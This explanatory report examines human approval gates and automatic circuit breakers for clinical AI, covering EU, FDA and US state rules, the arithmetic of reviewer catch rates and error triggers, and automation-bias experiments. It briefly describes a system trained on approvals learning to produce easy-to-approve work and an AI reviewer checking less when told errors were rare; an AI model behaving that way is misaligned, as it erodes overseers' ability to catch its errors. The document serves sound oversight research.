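# Human approval gates and automatic circuit breakers for clinical AI: what they catch and where they fail

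## What approval gates and circuit breakers are, and who requires them

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or related methods to help care for patients or decide who pays for that care. It reads scans, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, drafts prescriptions and messages, and sorts requests to insurers. Organisations that use it commonly rely on two controls to keep its mistakes from reaching patients. An approval gate prevents each AI output from taking effect until a named person accepts it, so it depends on that person's judgement. A circuit breaker automatically suspends or restricts the whole AI system when a measured quantity crosses a set limit.

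### One prescription, followed through

A hypothetical case shows how approval gates and circuit breakers fit together. A clinic uses an AI system to draft prescriptions from patients' records. A man with asthma writes in about frequent migraines, and the system drafts a prescription for propranolol, a beta-blocker that doctors often use to prevent them. Propranolol is non-selective, so it acts on the airways as well as the heart and can bring on a dangerous asthma attack.

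If his list of diagnoses includes asthma, the clinic's software blocks the draft before anybody sees it. This is a hard stop, a condition under which the system may not act on a case, whatever its own assessment. But if the asthma appears only in a scanned letter from a hospital, the rule misses it because it checks only the coded list. The draft then goes to a physician, who sees the drug, the dose, the patient's message and a button marked "accept". This approval gate is now the only check left. A physician who opens the letter or asks the man whether he ever wheezes will refuse the draft, but one who reads only the draft will accept it because the drug and dose look sensible.

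A circuit breaker helps when a fault affects many patients. For example, a software update might cut the link that carries diagnoses to the AI system, so that every chart arrives with an empty diagnosis list. The hard stop then fails for every patient, though the drafts look as good as before. If the clinic has set a breaker on the share of charts without diagnoses, that share rises sharply and the breaker suspends drafting. Physicians then write prescriptions themselves. This is the fallback, meaning what happens to patients and work once the AI system has stopped. A breaker on another quantity, such as the server's response time, would not trip. No breaker of this kind would have helped the man with the scanned letter, because one wrong draft does not noticeably change a rate.

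### The parts of an approval gate

A reviewer who sees only a bare draft can check little beyond whether it is plausible. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, recommends that a gate on medication orders display both the proposed action and the clinical reasoning behind it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in guidance discussed below, adds the inputs the software used, how its developers tested it, and any missing or unexpected data. In the example, a line reading "no diagnoses received" would have given the physician a reason to look further.

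The gate also needs a specific person who is competent to judge the question, has enough time to do so, and has the authority to refuse. That authority can be weak in practice. For example, a reviewer who can accept with one click but must write a justification for each refusal has an incentive to accept. The guide advises setting an expected review period long enough for the review to be meaningful.

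Then there is the moment of review. Three arrangements are in use, and people often call all of them "human oversight".

- **Approval of every case.** Nothing takes effect until a person accepts it. Only this arrangement is an approval gate in the full sense.
- **Escalation.** The system decides most cases and hands single cases to a clinician. The clinician sees only what the system has singled out as doubtful or risky. A confident mistake goes straight through, and in the example the system had no reason to doubt itself.
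- **Retrospective review.** A clinician checks decisions after they have taken effect, in full or by sample. By then the patient may have swallowed the tablets.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts review after the fact only where staff can readily reverse the action, the volume is too high for case-by-case approval, and another mechanism reliably flags unusual actions before they cause harm. It therefore calls for case-by-case approval of clinical orders and changes to a medication list. It allows periodic review by the institution for prior authorisation, in which an insurer is asked to agree to treatment beforehand, but warns that an error will already be in an outside company's system before anyone reviews it. Utah's agreements with AI prescribing companies start with approval of every case and move in stages towards review after the fact.

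The last part is the log, for which the guide calls for a record of which AI agent handled which patient's data, when, and with what result. To judge the gate, a hospital would also have to record what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, and whether the reviewer accepted, changed or refused the output. Those records would yield only an override rate. The catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer or trigger stops, is more useful, but calculating it requires an independent check of which outputs were wrong. The same check is needed to count false overrides, in which a reviewer changes a correct AI output into a wrong one.

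### How a reviewer can be present and still miss the error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output even when other available information contradicts it. The FDA's guidance describes two kinds of error that result. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the physician accepts the propranolol. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, if the clinic's software usually warns of drug interactions but misses one, a physician who assumes the prescription is safe because no warning appeared makes an omission error.

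The US federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a related problem called automation complacency, in which people monitor automated systems poorly, especially when the systems are highly reliable. It also notes that hospitals often adopt AI tools to reduce clinicians' workload, and that clinicians may achieve that reduction by checking less carefully. A gate that required a full second look at every output would use up much of the time the tool saved.

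Rubber-stamping is approving outputs, whether or not they are correct, without examining them closely enough to catch errors. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of a clinician who approves an AI-generated order in under five seconds, and treats an override rate close to zero as a possible warning sign. The rate alone does not establish rubber-stamping, because a very accurate system would also produce few overrides.

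### The parts of a circuit breaker

The term "circuit breaker" comes from electrical engineering, where a breaker opens a circuit when the current rises too high. Stock exchanges borrowed it for rules that halt trading after a steep fall in prices, and software engineers use it for code that stops sending requests to a failing service. AI researchers also use it for a separate technique that interrupts harmful output inside a model as it forms.

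A clinical circuit breaker trips when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers*, an entry in a catalogue of assurance techniques, gives the example of a diagnostic system that stops making recommendations if its confidence drops below 85%, its error rate passes 2%, or it responds too slowly. Response time is easy to measure but has little to do with whether a diagnosis is right. Confidence is available immediately, but it is the model's own estimate, and a model can be confidently wrong. The error rate matters most to a hospital, but it is only available later because somebody first has to establish the correct diagnosis.

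That lateness is one source of detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the control's response. Another is drift, a change in patients, data or practice that alters a deployed model's accuracy, often too slowly to be noticeable on any single day. According to the Turing Institute's entry, gradual decline can stay within normal ranges while damage builds up. Tightening the limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, each of which takes a working tool out of use.

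When a breaker trips, it can shut the system down, slow it, restrict it to simpler functions or switch to a backup. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests fitting the triggers to the task. An agent that sorts messages might pause if an unusual share of them goes to one destination, and a prior-authorisation agent might pause if one insurer's approval rate differs sharply from its usual level. The guide recommends that clinical and informatics staff choose these triggers together rather than leaving the choice to the vendor.

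The hospital also has to decide who may pause the system by hand, who may restart it, and what the fallback is. In ordinary software, a circuit breaker can reset itself after a fixed time and try again. In a clinic, that would put a faulty system back into use unless someone had found the cause, so deciding who may restart the system matters about as much as deciding what triggers a pause. The guide also calls for rehearsals and states that an untested circuit breaker is not a safety feature. Rehearsals can reveal that a pause does not reach every component, or that the fallback needs staff who are absent at night and on weekends.

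### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The main legal sources for these controls are the European Union's AI Act, FDA guidance and a growing set of US state laws. Drug factories have separate rules on human sign-off. A rule can require that a person be present, or it can require that the person's review find errors at some acceptable rate. This difference is easy to miss in legal language.

Article 14 of the AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar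 procedure.

This comes close to requiring both controls but does not require either. An output that a person can override may still take effect before anyone approves it. The stop button is manual and isn't tied to a limit on any measured quantity, and the "safe state" refers to the system, not to the patients who were depending on it. The Act does contain one true approval gate, but it covers remote biometric identification, not diagnoses or prescriptions. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

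Article 14 requires oversight to be "effective" and to prevent or minimise risks to health, but this would be difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the law requires awareness of automation bias but does not regulate the bias itself. It also places this duty on the provider, although the bias arises at the deployer, the hospital or insurer that uses the system and sets the workload and deadlines. Deployers have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. To prove bias, a regulator would often need to know what the unbiased decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

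Those standards are late, which has delayed the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore does not yet bind any hospital or manufacturer.

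It may also bind fewer of them than the original text suggested. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and there it may limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, if overall protection does not fall. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a model already on the market before the relevant date can also stay on sale without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

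Two smaller amendments affect how well the controls would work. Under the revised Article 4, organisations must still support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Circuit breakers need data from monitoring AI systems after sale, for which the Commission will now publish a voluntary template instead of the binding one the original Act provided for.

### The FDA's guidance on decision support

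In the United States, the promise of human review helps determine whether the FDA regulates a product. Under federal law, some software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation from March 2026, covers the agency's January 2026 guidance, which explains the four criteria that such software must meet. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information of the kind that clinicians ordinarily discuss, and must support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

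In the guidance's examples, software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood pressure can escape oversight, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider other information. A tool that recommends one specific antibiotic can also escape oversight if only one option is clinically appropriate. The invented clinic's system probably would not meet that condition, since several drugs prevent migraine and the system recommends only one.

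Of the texts discussed here, the FDA guidance has the most developed account of what a reviewer needs, but its test applies to the product's design and intended use. A developer satisfies the test by supplying information that would allow an independent review, and the FDA suggests usability testing only for some cases. The criteria do not cover whether clinicians at a given hospital read that information. They also do not require a minimum review time, a record of overrides, or a circuit breaker. The guidance is non-binding and written for manufacturers. If clinicians in practice accept nearly all of the software's recommendations, it has escaped device regulation because of a review that does not take place.

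### State laws on insurance denials

The clearest approval gates in American law apply to insurers. A growing number of states require a clinician to make or approve any decision to refuse payment because a treatment is not medically necessary. California led with *California SB 1120* (2024), archived by AGORA. Under the statute, an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The insurer's letter to the provider about the decision must give the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number.

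RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that seven states passed laws on the subject in 2026. The table lists these laws alongside those of California and Arizona.

| Law | In force from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | A clinician decides medical necessity after considering the individual case |
| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Only licensed clinicians deny requests on medical grounds; insurers report AI-aided denials yearly |
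| Arizona HB 2175 | After 30 June 2026 | The medical director reviews each denial individually |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review; a qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the final decision |
| Alabama SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | Insurers disclose AI use, look at the individual patient and certify their accuracy monitoring yearly |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | 1 January 2027 | A competent professional reviews and approves each denial |
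| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves each adverse decision |
| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | Adverse decisions rest on a reviewer's independent medical judgement |
| Illinois SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | A person reviews each decision to reduce a claim to a cheaper billing code |

Some of these texts require more than a person's presence. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which never mentions AI, requires the medical director to "exercise independent medical judgment" and forbids sole reliance on recommendations from any other source. Independent judgment is a mental act, and the statute does not specify what evidence would show that it took place. A director who reads the AI's recommendation and then glances at the file has arguably not relied solely on the recommendation. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026)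 goes further on evidence by requiring insurers to keep audit logs, review the AI system's performance periodically, and tell the state what qualifications their reviewers have and whether a person must approve a denial.

The California, Arizona and Colorado statutes do not set a minimum review time per case, limit a reviewer's caseload, or require a test of whether reviewers would notice a wrong denial. California does set a maximum time, giving insurers five business days for a routine decision and 72 hours for an urgent one. California's restriction on AI covers only denials, delays and modifications, and Colorado expressly allows AI to help with expedited approvals. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent refused care, but it means that an AI system's mistaken approvals may go unreviewed.

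Maryland has something closer to the monitoring half of a circuit breaker. A 2025 law there requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. Another Maryland law, in force since June 2026, lets the state's insurance commissioner investigate significant increases in denials, according to RISE Health. Neither law sets a fixed limit or triggers an automatic suspension, and insurers can issue a quarter's worth of denials before the figures reach the commissioner.

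Federal law adds little to this. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans within the public programme for older and disabled Americans, have had to base such decisions on individual circumstances and have clinicians review denials. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in May that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare generally. Meanwhile, an executive order in late 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*.

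After legislating on AI in insurance, California passed a bill on AI that informs treatment in hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. The April 2026 draft would have required these providers to ensure that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving a decision based on the software's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July, the board was describing a weaker duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgement. A clinic whose physicians could refuse any draft but never did might well comply with the July wording. The governor signed the bill, which entered the statute book on 30 September 2026, according to the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026).

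## The arithmetic of what a reviewer or a trigger can catch

The laws and guidance described above mostly require a qualified person to review what an AI system produces. Whether this review reduces the errors that reach patients depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how often the reviewer makes a correct output wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how these quantities combine and how long a fault can continue before a circuit breaker trips.

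### When review lowers the number of errors

Call the AI's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate s, and the share of correct outputs lost to false overrides f. Assume that a reviewer who catches an error also fixes it. Per output, review then removes e × s errors and adds (1 − e) × f new ones, so it lowers the total only if

e × s > (1 − e) × f.

Setting the two sides equal and solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

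e = f / (s + f).

Suppose the clinic's AI system drafts 1,000 prescriptions, and the physician catches 60% of the wrong drafts and spoils 2% of the correct ones.

| Per 1,000 drafts | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong drafts the physician misses | 20 | 4 |
| Correct drafts the physician spoils | 19 | about 20 |
| Wrong after review | 39 | about 24 |

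The break-even AI error rate is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. A physician who reviews equally well in both cases therefore reduces total errors with the weaker AI but increases them with the better one. If the physician approved all of the better AI's outputs unread, only ten errors would remain.

When nearly all the AI's drafts are correct, false overrides matter more than catches. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% lowers the break-even only from 3.2% to 2.2%, but cutting false overrides from 2% to 0.2% lowers it from 3.2% to 0.3%. Assuming a 60% catch rate may also be too optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors. At a 30% catch rate, the break-even is about 6%, and review would increase the errors in the first column from 50 to 54.

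Some models of human review leave out false overrides. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) assume that the final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the person fails to notice. Under this assumption, review can never increase errors. The assumption is reasonable for a task such as copying a number from a form, where the reviewer can see the right answer. It is less reasonable for a prescription, because a physician may replace a suitable drug with a worse one.

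### When some errors do more harm than others

The break-even formula counts every error as equally harmful, but needlessly switching a patient from one adequate drug to another is much less serious than prescribing a beta-blocker to a man with asthma. Suppose that two of the errors made by the AI that makes ten errors in 1,000 drafts are severe, and that each does 20 times the harm of an ordinary error. If an ordinary error does one unit of harm, the total without review is 48 units, with 40 from the severe errors and eight from the rest.

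If the six errors the physician catches include both severe ones, four ordinary errors remain. Adding the 20 false overrides, at one unit each, brings the total harm to about 24 units. Review has then halved the harm, even though it has more than doubled the number of errors. If the physician instead catches six ordinary errors and misses both severe ones, the total harm is about 62 units. The catch rate is 60% in both cases, so a hospital that knows only its overall catch rate can't tell whether its gate does good or harm.

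Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, treats review as worthwhile if the fall in the error rate, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the review. In the example with an AI error rate of 5%, review lowers the rate by 1.1 percentage points to 3.9%, so an average error must cost at least 91 times as much as a review. If the physician's time costs $5 per draft, that is about $455, which many prescribing errors would exceed and many errors in routine messages would not. The rule implies that a hospital should not use one threshold for every task.

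### Why the catch rate falls as errors become rarer

Research on visual search suggests that the catch rate falls when errors are rare, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear (the prevalence effect). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. The calculations so far have used the same catch rate whatever the AI's error rate.

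*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. About 1% of all the mammograms in that workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the normal workload. The conditions also differed in that the radiologists knew during the second reading that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, but as the researchers point out, one would expect that to make people less careful.

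False alarms also fell when cancer was rare, from 27% to 20%, although the difference was not statistically significant. This pattern suggests that people demand more evidence before reporting a problem, not that they see less well. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the threshold for reporting a target rose sharply when targets were rare, while the ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

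For a gate, this means s and f tend to fall together. If the mammogram readers were reviewers in the formula, the break-even would hardly move, from about 23% with the common cancers to 22% with the rare ones. The harm would change much more, because the readers would make fewer needless recalls but miss more cancers.

The effect may be weaker in clinics than in laboratories. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and clinicians who approve AI drafts seldom get that feedback. Smaller studies also reported bigger effects, which may reflect publication bias. Finding a lump in an image is also a different task from noticing that a diagnosis is missing from a chart. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested document checking, but the reviewer was an AI model and the documents were financial summaries. When told that errors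 were rare, the model checked less and let more errors through.

Attention also declines with time on the task. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had people watch for one automation failure in a flight simulation. Participants who had other tasks to do at the same time monitored the automation less well than they monitored engine faults under manual control. More of them noticed the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, found that 96 participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse under a heavy workload. But their detection hardly varied as the automation's reliability rose from 70% to 95%, so a more reliable system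 does not always make its monitors less alert.

Reviewers also have less reason to look hard as the AI's error rate falls. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a physician who spends one minute on each draft and catches 60% of the errors will catch one, on average, for every 33 minutes of work. At an error rate of 1%, the physician will catch one every 2.8 hours, and at 0.1%, one every 28 hours. Yin and colleagues prove that if an employer rewards reviewers in proportion to the accuracy of the final output, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to one divided by the AI's error rate. More elaborate rewards based on accuracy alone do not remove the problem.

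Their remedy is to plant a known share of wrong outputs and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them, so that reviewers' effort no longer depends on how often the AI itself errs. Planted errors would also let a hospital measure its catch rate, as long as it could reliably keep them from reaching patients.

Harm can rise with volume even if the error rate after review falls. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an agency halves its error rate while applications triple, so it makes 1.5 times as many harmful approvals as before.

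### Skill, and Bainbridge's argument

A reviewer can also lose the skill that review requires. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the ordinary work through which operators learn and stay in practice, yet leaves them responsible for the abnormal cases. Operators therefore become less prepared to step in as more of their work is automated.

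*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little direction. It summarizes the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who spends the day approving an agent's steps gets less practice at the task, follows less of what the agent is doing, and tires of approving. The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of quality and train the system on them, it learns from a tired reviewer to produce work that is easy to approve. The paper recommends regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks and planted errors.

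This position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them about programming or essay writing. It considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. That explains why agents are harder to review, but it does not show how fast a clinician's skill declines.

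The closest medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, and it conflicts. In a study of several centres, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that the share of procedures done without AI in which doctors detected an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres introduced AI for other procedures. Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that this observational design cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or patient mix. Bauer (2026) adds in *The Institutional Window* that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the decline and that the journal has published a correction.

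*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) then followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal, which is not a significant change. The inexperienced ones did not lose skill either, although some did few procedures in the last phase. In both studies, doctors still performed the whole examination themselves. Bainbridge's argument concerns people who mainly supervise, so neither result settles what would happen to a physician who stopped writing prescriptions and only approved them.

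### Why two reviewers do not multiply their catch rates

A hospital worried about a 60% catch rate might add a second reviewer. If the two missed errors independently, together they would miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, and catch 84%. But they look at the same draft and chart and tend to find the same errors hard to spot, so together they would probably catch less than 84%.

Suppose that 60% of the wrong drafts contain an error visible on the approval screen, which each of two physicians catches 90% of the time. The other 40% are wrong because of something in a scanned letter, which each physician catches only 15% of the time. Each physician's overall catch rate is 60%. Together they catch 99% of the visible errors but only 28% of the hidden ones, or about 70% overall. The second physician adds about ten percentage points, instead of the 24 expected if each physician had the same 60% chance of catching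 any error.

Adding a second physician can also increase false overrides. If either physician may refuse a draft and each wrongly refuses 2% of the correct ones at random, together they refuse almost 4%. With 50 wrong drafts in 1,000, the pair would miss about 15 and wrongly refuse about 38 correct ones. That total of roughly 52 errors is worse than the 39 with one physician and slightly worse than the 50 with no review. Letting the second physician overrule the first's mistaken refusals would reduce the false overrides.

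This calculation still assumes that each physician decides alone, but in practice the second often knows what the first concluded. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on medication checks, cites observations in which nurses did over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. An AI draft can influence both reviewers in the same way before either has formed a view.

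Using an AI system as the second reviewer does not guarantee independence. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from mammography that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. The seven errors that all the systems missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The asthma missing from the coded list is also an omission. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also have accumulated when the systems' results were combined.

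Training can change how many errors reviewers share. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the first, AI help during training made individuals more accurate but led to more shared errors than AI help during diagnosis. In the second, people who had AI help in an earlier round of diagnosis later shared fewer errors when working unaided. Whether AI makes reviewers' mistakes more alike therefore seems to depend on when they use it.

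### A trigger that counts errors

The clinic could also set a circuit breaker on the AI's error rate. Suppose the clinic checks 100 drafts a week against the correct answers, the AI is normally wrong in 5% of them, and the breaker trips if the clinic finds ten or more errors in a week.

Suppose a system handles 100 cases a week with a normal error rate of 5%, and its circuit breaker trips at ten or more errors in a week. If the cases are independent, the binomial distribution gives a 2.8% chance of reaching ten errors in a normal week, so the breaker trips falsely about once in 35 weeks. If a fault doubles the error rate to 10%, the chance of tripping each week is 55%, and the breaker takes an average of 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8 weeks, to trip. If the rate rises only to 7%, it takes about six weeks on average.

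This assumes that the clinic knows at the end of each week which drafts were wrong. If it must wait 30 days for patient outcomes to find out, the average delay between a doubling of the error rate and the breaker tripping rises from 1.8 to about 6.1 weeks. Suppose the clinic issues 1,000 drafts a week and checks a sample of 100. The fault then adds 50 wrong drafts a week, which comes to about 90 before the breaker trips with weekly results and about 300 with the 30-day wait. Missing or distorted outcome data would make this worse.

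Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest shortening the wait by monitoring an earlier outcome. A hospital with a model that predicts 30-day survival could track how well it predicts survival to day five. They also recommend monitoring the model's inputs, which are available immediately, as the clinic's breaker on empty diagnosis lists does. But a change in inputs does not always mean the outputs have become worse.

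### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

The simple trigger counts each week separately. Five consecutive weeks with nine errors each would never trip it, even though that pattern is very unlikely if the true rate is 5%. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total across weeks. Each week the clinic adds the number of errors minus an allowance set somewhat above the normal level, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. The breaker trips when the total reaches a limit.

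With an allowance of six and a limit of six, a week with nine errors adds three to the total, so a second such week brings it to six and trips the breaker. The table compares this chart with two simple triggers, again assuming 100 checked drafts a week and no wait for outcomes.

| Rule | Average time between false trips | Average delay if errors rise to 10% | Average delay if errors rise to 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
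| 10 or more errors in a week | 35 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 6.2 weeks |
| 12 or more errors in a week | 234 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 21 weeks |
| CUSUM, allowance 6, limit 6 | 49 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 5.7 weeks |

The CUSUM trips falsely less often than the first trigger and detects the smaller deterioration slightly sooner, but it takes a little longer to detect a doubling. The second trigger almost never trips falsely, but it takes five months to detect a moderate decline. Checking more cases each week would allow both fewer false trips and shorter delays.

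Feng and colleagues simulated CUSUM charts for a hypothetical tool that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure. They changed the relationship between the inputs and the outcome at the 30th patient, and the chart signalled at the 35th. It signalled this quickly because the change was large and blood-pressure readings were available within minutes. They caution that such charts come from manufacturing, where data are more uniform than in hospitals.

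### One catastrophic error

All these rules detect a sustained change in a rate, so errors must occur before the breaker can trip. Suppose the AI produces a draft with a fatal error once in 50,000. At 1,000 drafts a week, that is about one a year. The clinic's weekly sample of 100 would miss it nine times out of ten, and if the sample did include it, the error count might rise only from five to six.

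The clinic could set a separate breaker to trip after a single death, which would protect later patients if the same fault were still present, but not the patient who died. Even after 150,000 drafts over nearly three years without a fatal error, the clinic could be 95% confident only that the rate of fatal errors was below about one in 50,000.

Only a hard stop or an approval gate can protect that first patient. The hard stop works only if somebody foresaw the dangerous combination, and the prevalence effect suggests that physicians are less likely to notice an error they have never seen before.

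### When stopping makes things worse

Tripping a circuit breaker helps patients only if the fallback is safer than the faulty system. The physician in the earlier example catches 60% of the AI's errors and introduces errors into 2% of its correct drafts. After the AI's error rate doubles to 10%, that physician's review leaves 58 errors in 1,000 prescriptions. If physicians who write prescriptions themselves make 40 errors in 1,000, stopping the AI prevents 18. A false trip adds only one error per 1,000, because the healthy system with review would have left 39.

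Now suppose the fallback is a small night staff that makes 70 errors in 1,000. Stopping the faulty AI adds 12 errors, and a false trip adds 31. Prescriptions delayed because the staff can't keep up would add to the harm. In that clinic, restricting the AI to simpler cases or adding reviewers could be safer than shutting it down. Choosing a sensible limit for the breaker therefore requires an estimate of the fallback's error rate.

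That error rate can also get worse as the AI improves. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. The better the checker, the less the organisation gains from keeping its staff in practice. In their numerical illustration, which uses chosen assumptions rather than observations, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the one with the weakest. When the checker first fails, staff used to the best one detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff used to the weakest. Staff used to the best checker can raise their detection to 50.6% without further training if they accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% during the interruption.

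Other industries set minimum amounts of practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. The EU's AI Act has no such minimum. It requires competent overseers but, as Gan and Gan point out, does not specify how they are to stay competent once AI does the routine work.

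## Experiments in which clinicians review wrong AI output

The arithmetic above assumed a catch rate. To measure one, researchers give clinicians AI output that is partly wrong and count the errors the clinicians miss. The researchers can identify the errors because they planted them or already had the right answers, which a hospital seldom has for its live cases.

### Scans that arrive with a wrong suggestion

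In the best-known experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks (Dratsch, Chen et al., *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each image came with a suggested rating, presented as the output of an AI system. The AI was simulated, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

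These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading. Right suggestions may have raised accuracy to 80%, just as wrong ones lowered it to 20%, so the gap may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions alone. Wrong suggestions are still a problem for an approval gate, because even the most experienced radiologists ended with a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

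*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided reading. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Readers rated their suspicion on a scale, so those who no longer called a scan unremarkable had not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm.

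When the AI misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look again, whereas a false alarm gives them something to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave false-negative suggestions. The readers also fixed their eyes on these cases less often and for less time, which suggests that part of the problem is a less careful search, before readers judge what they see.

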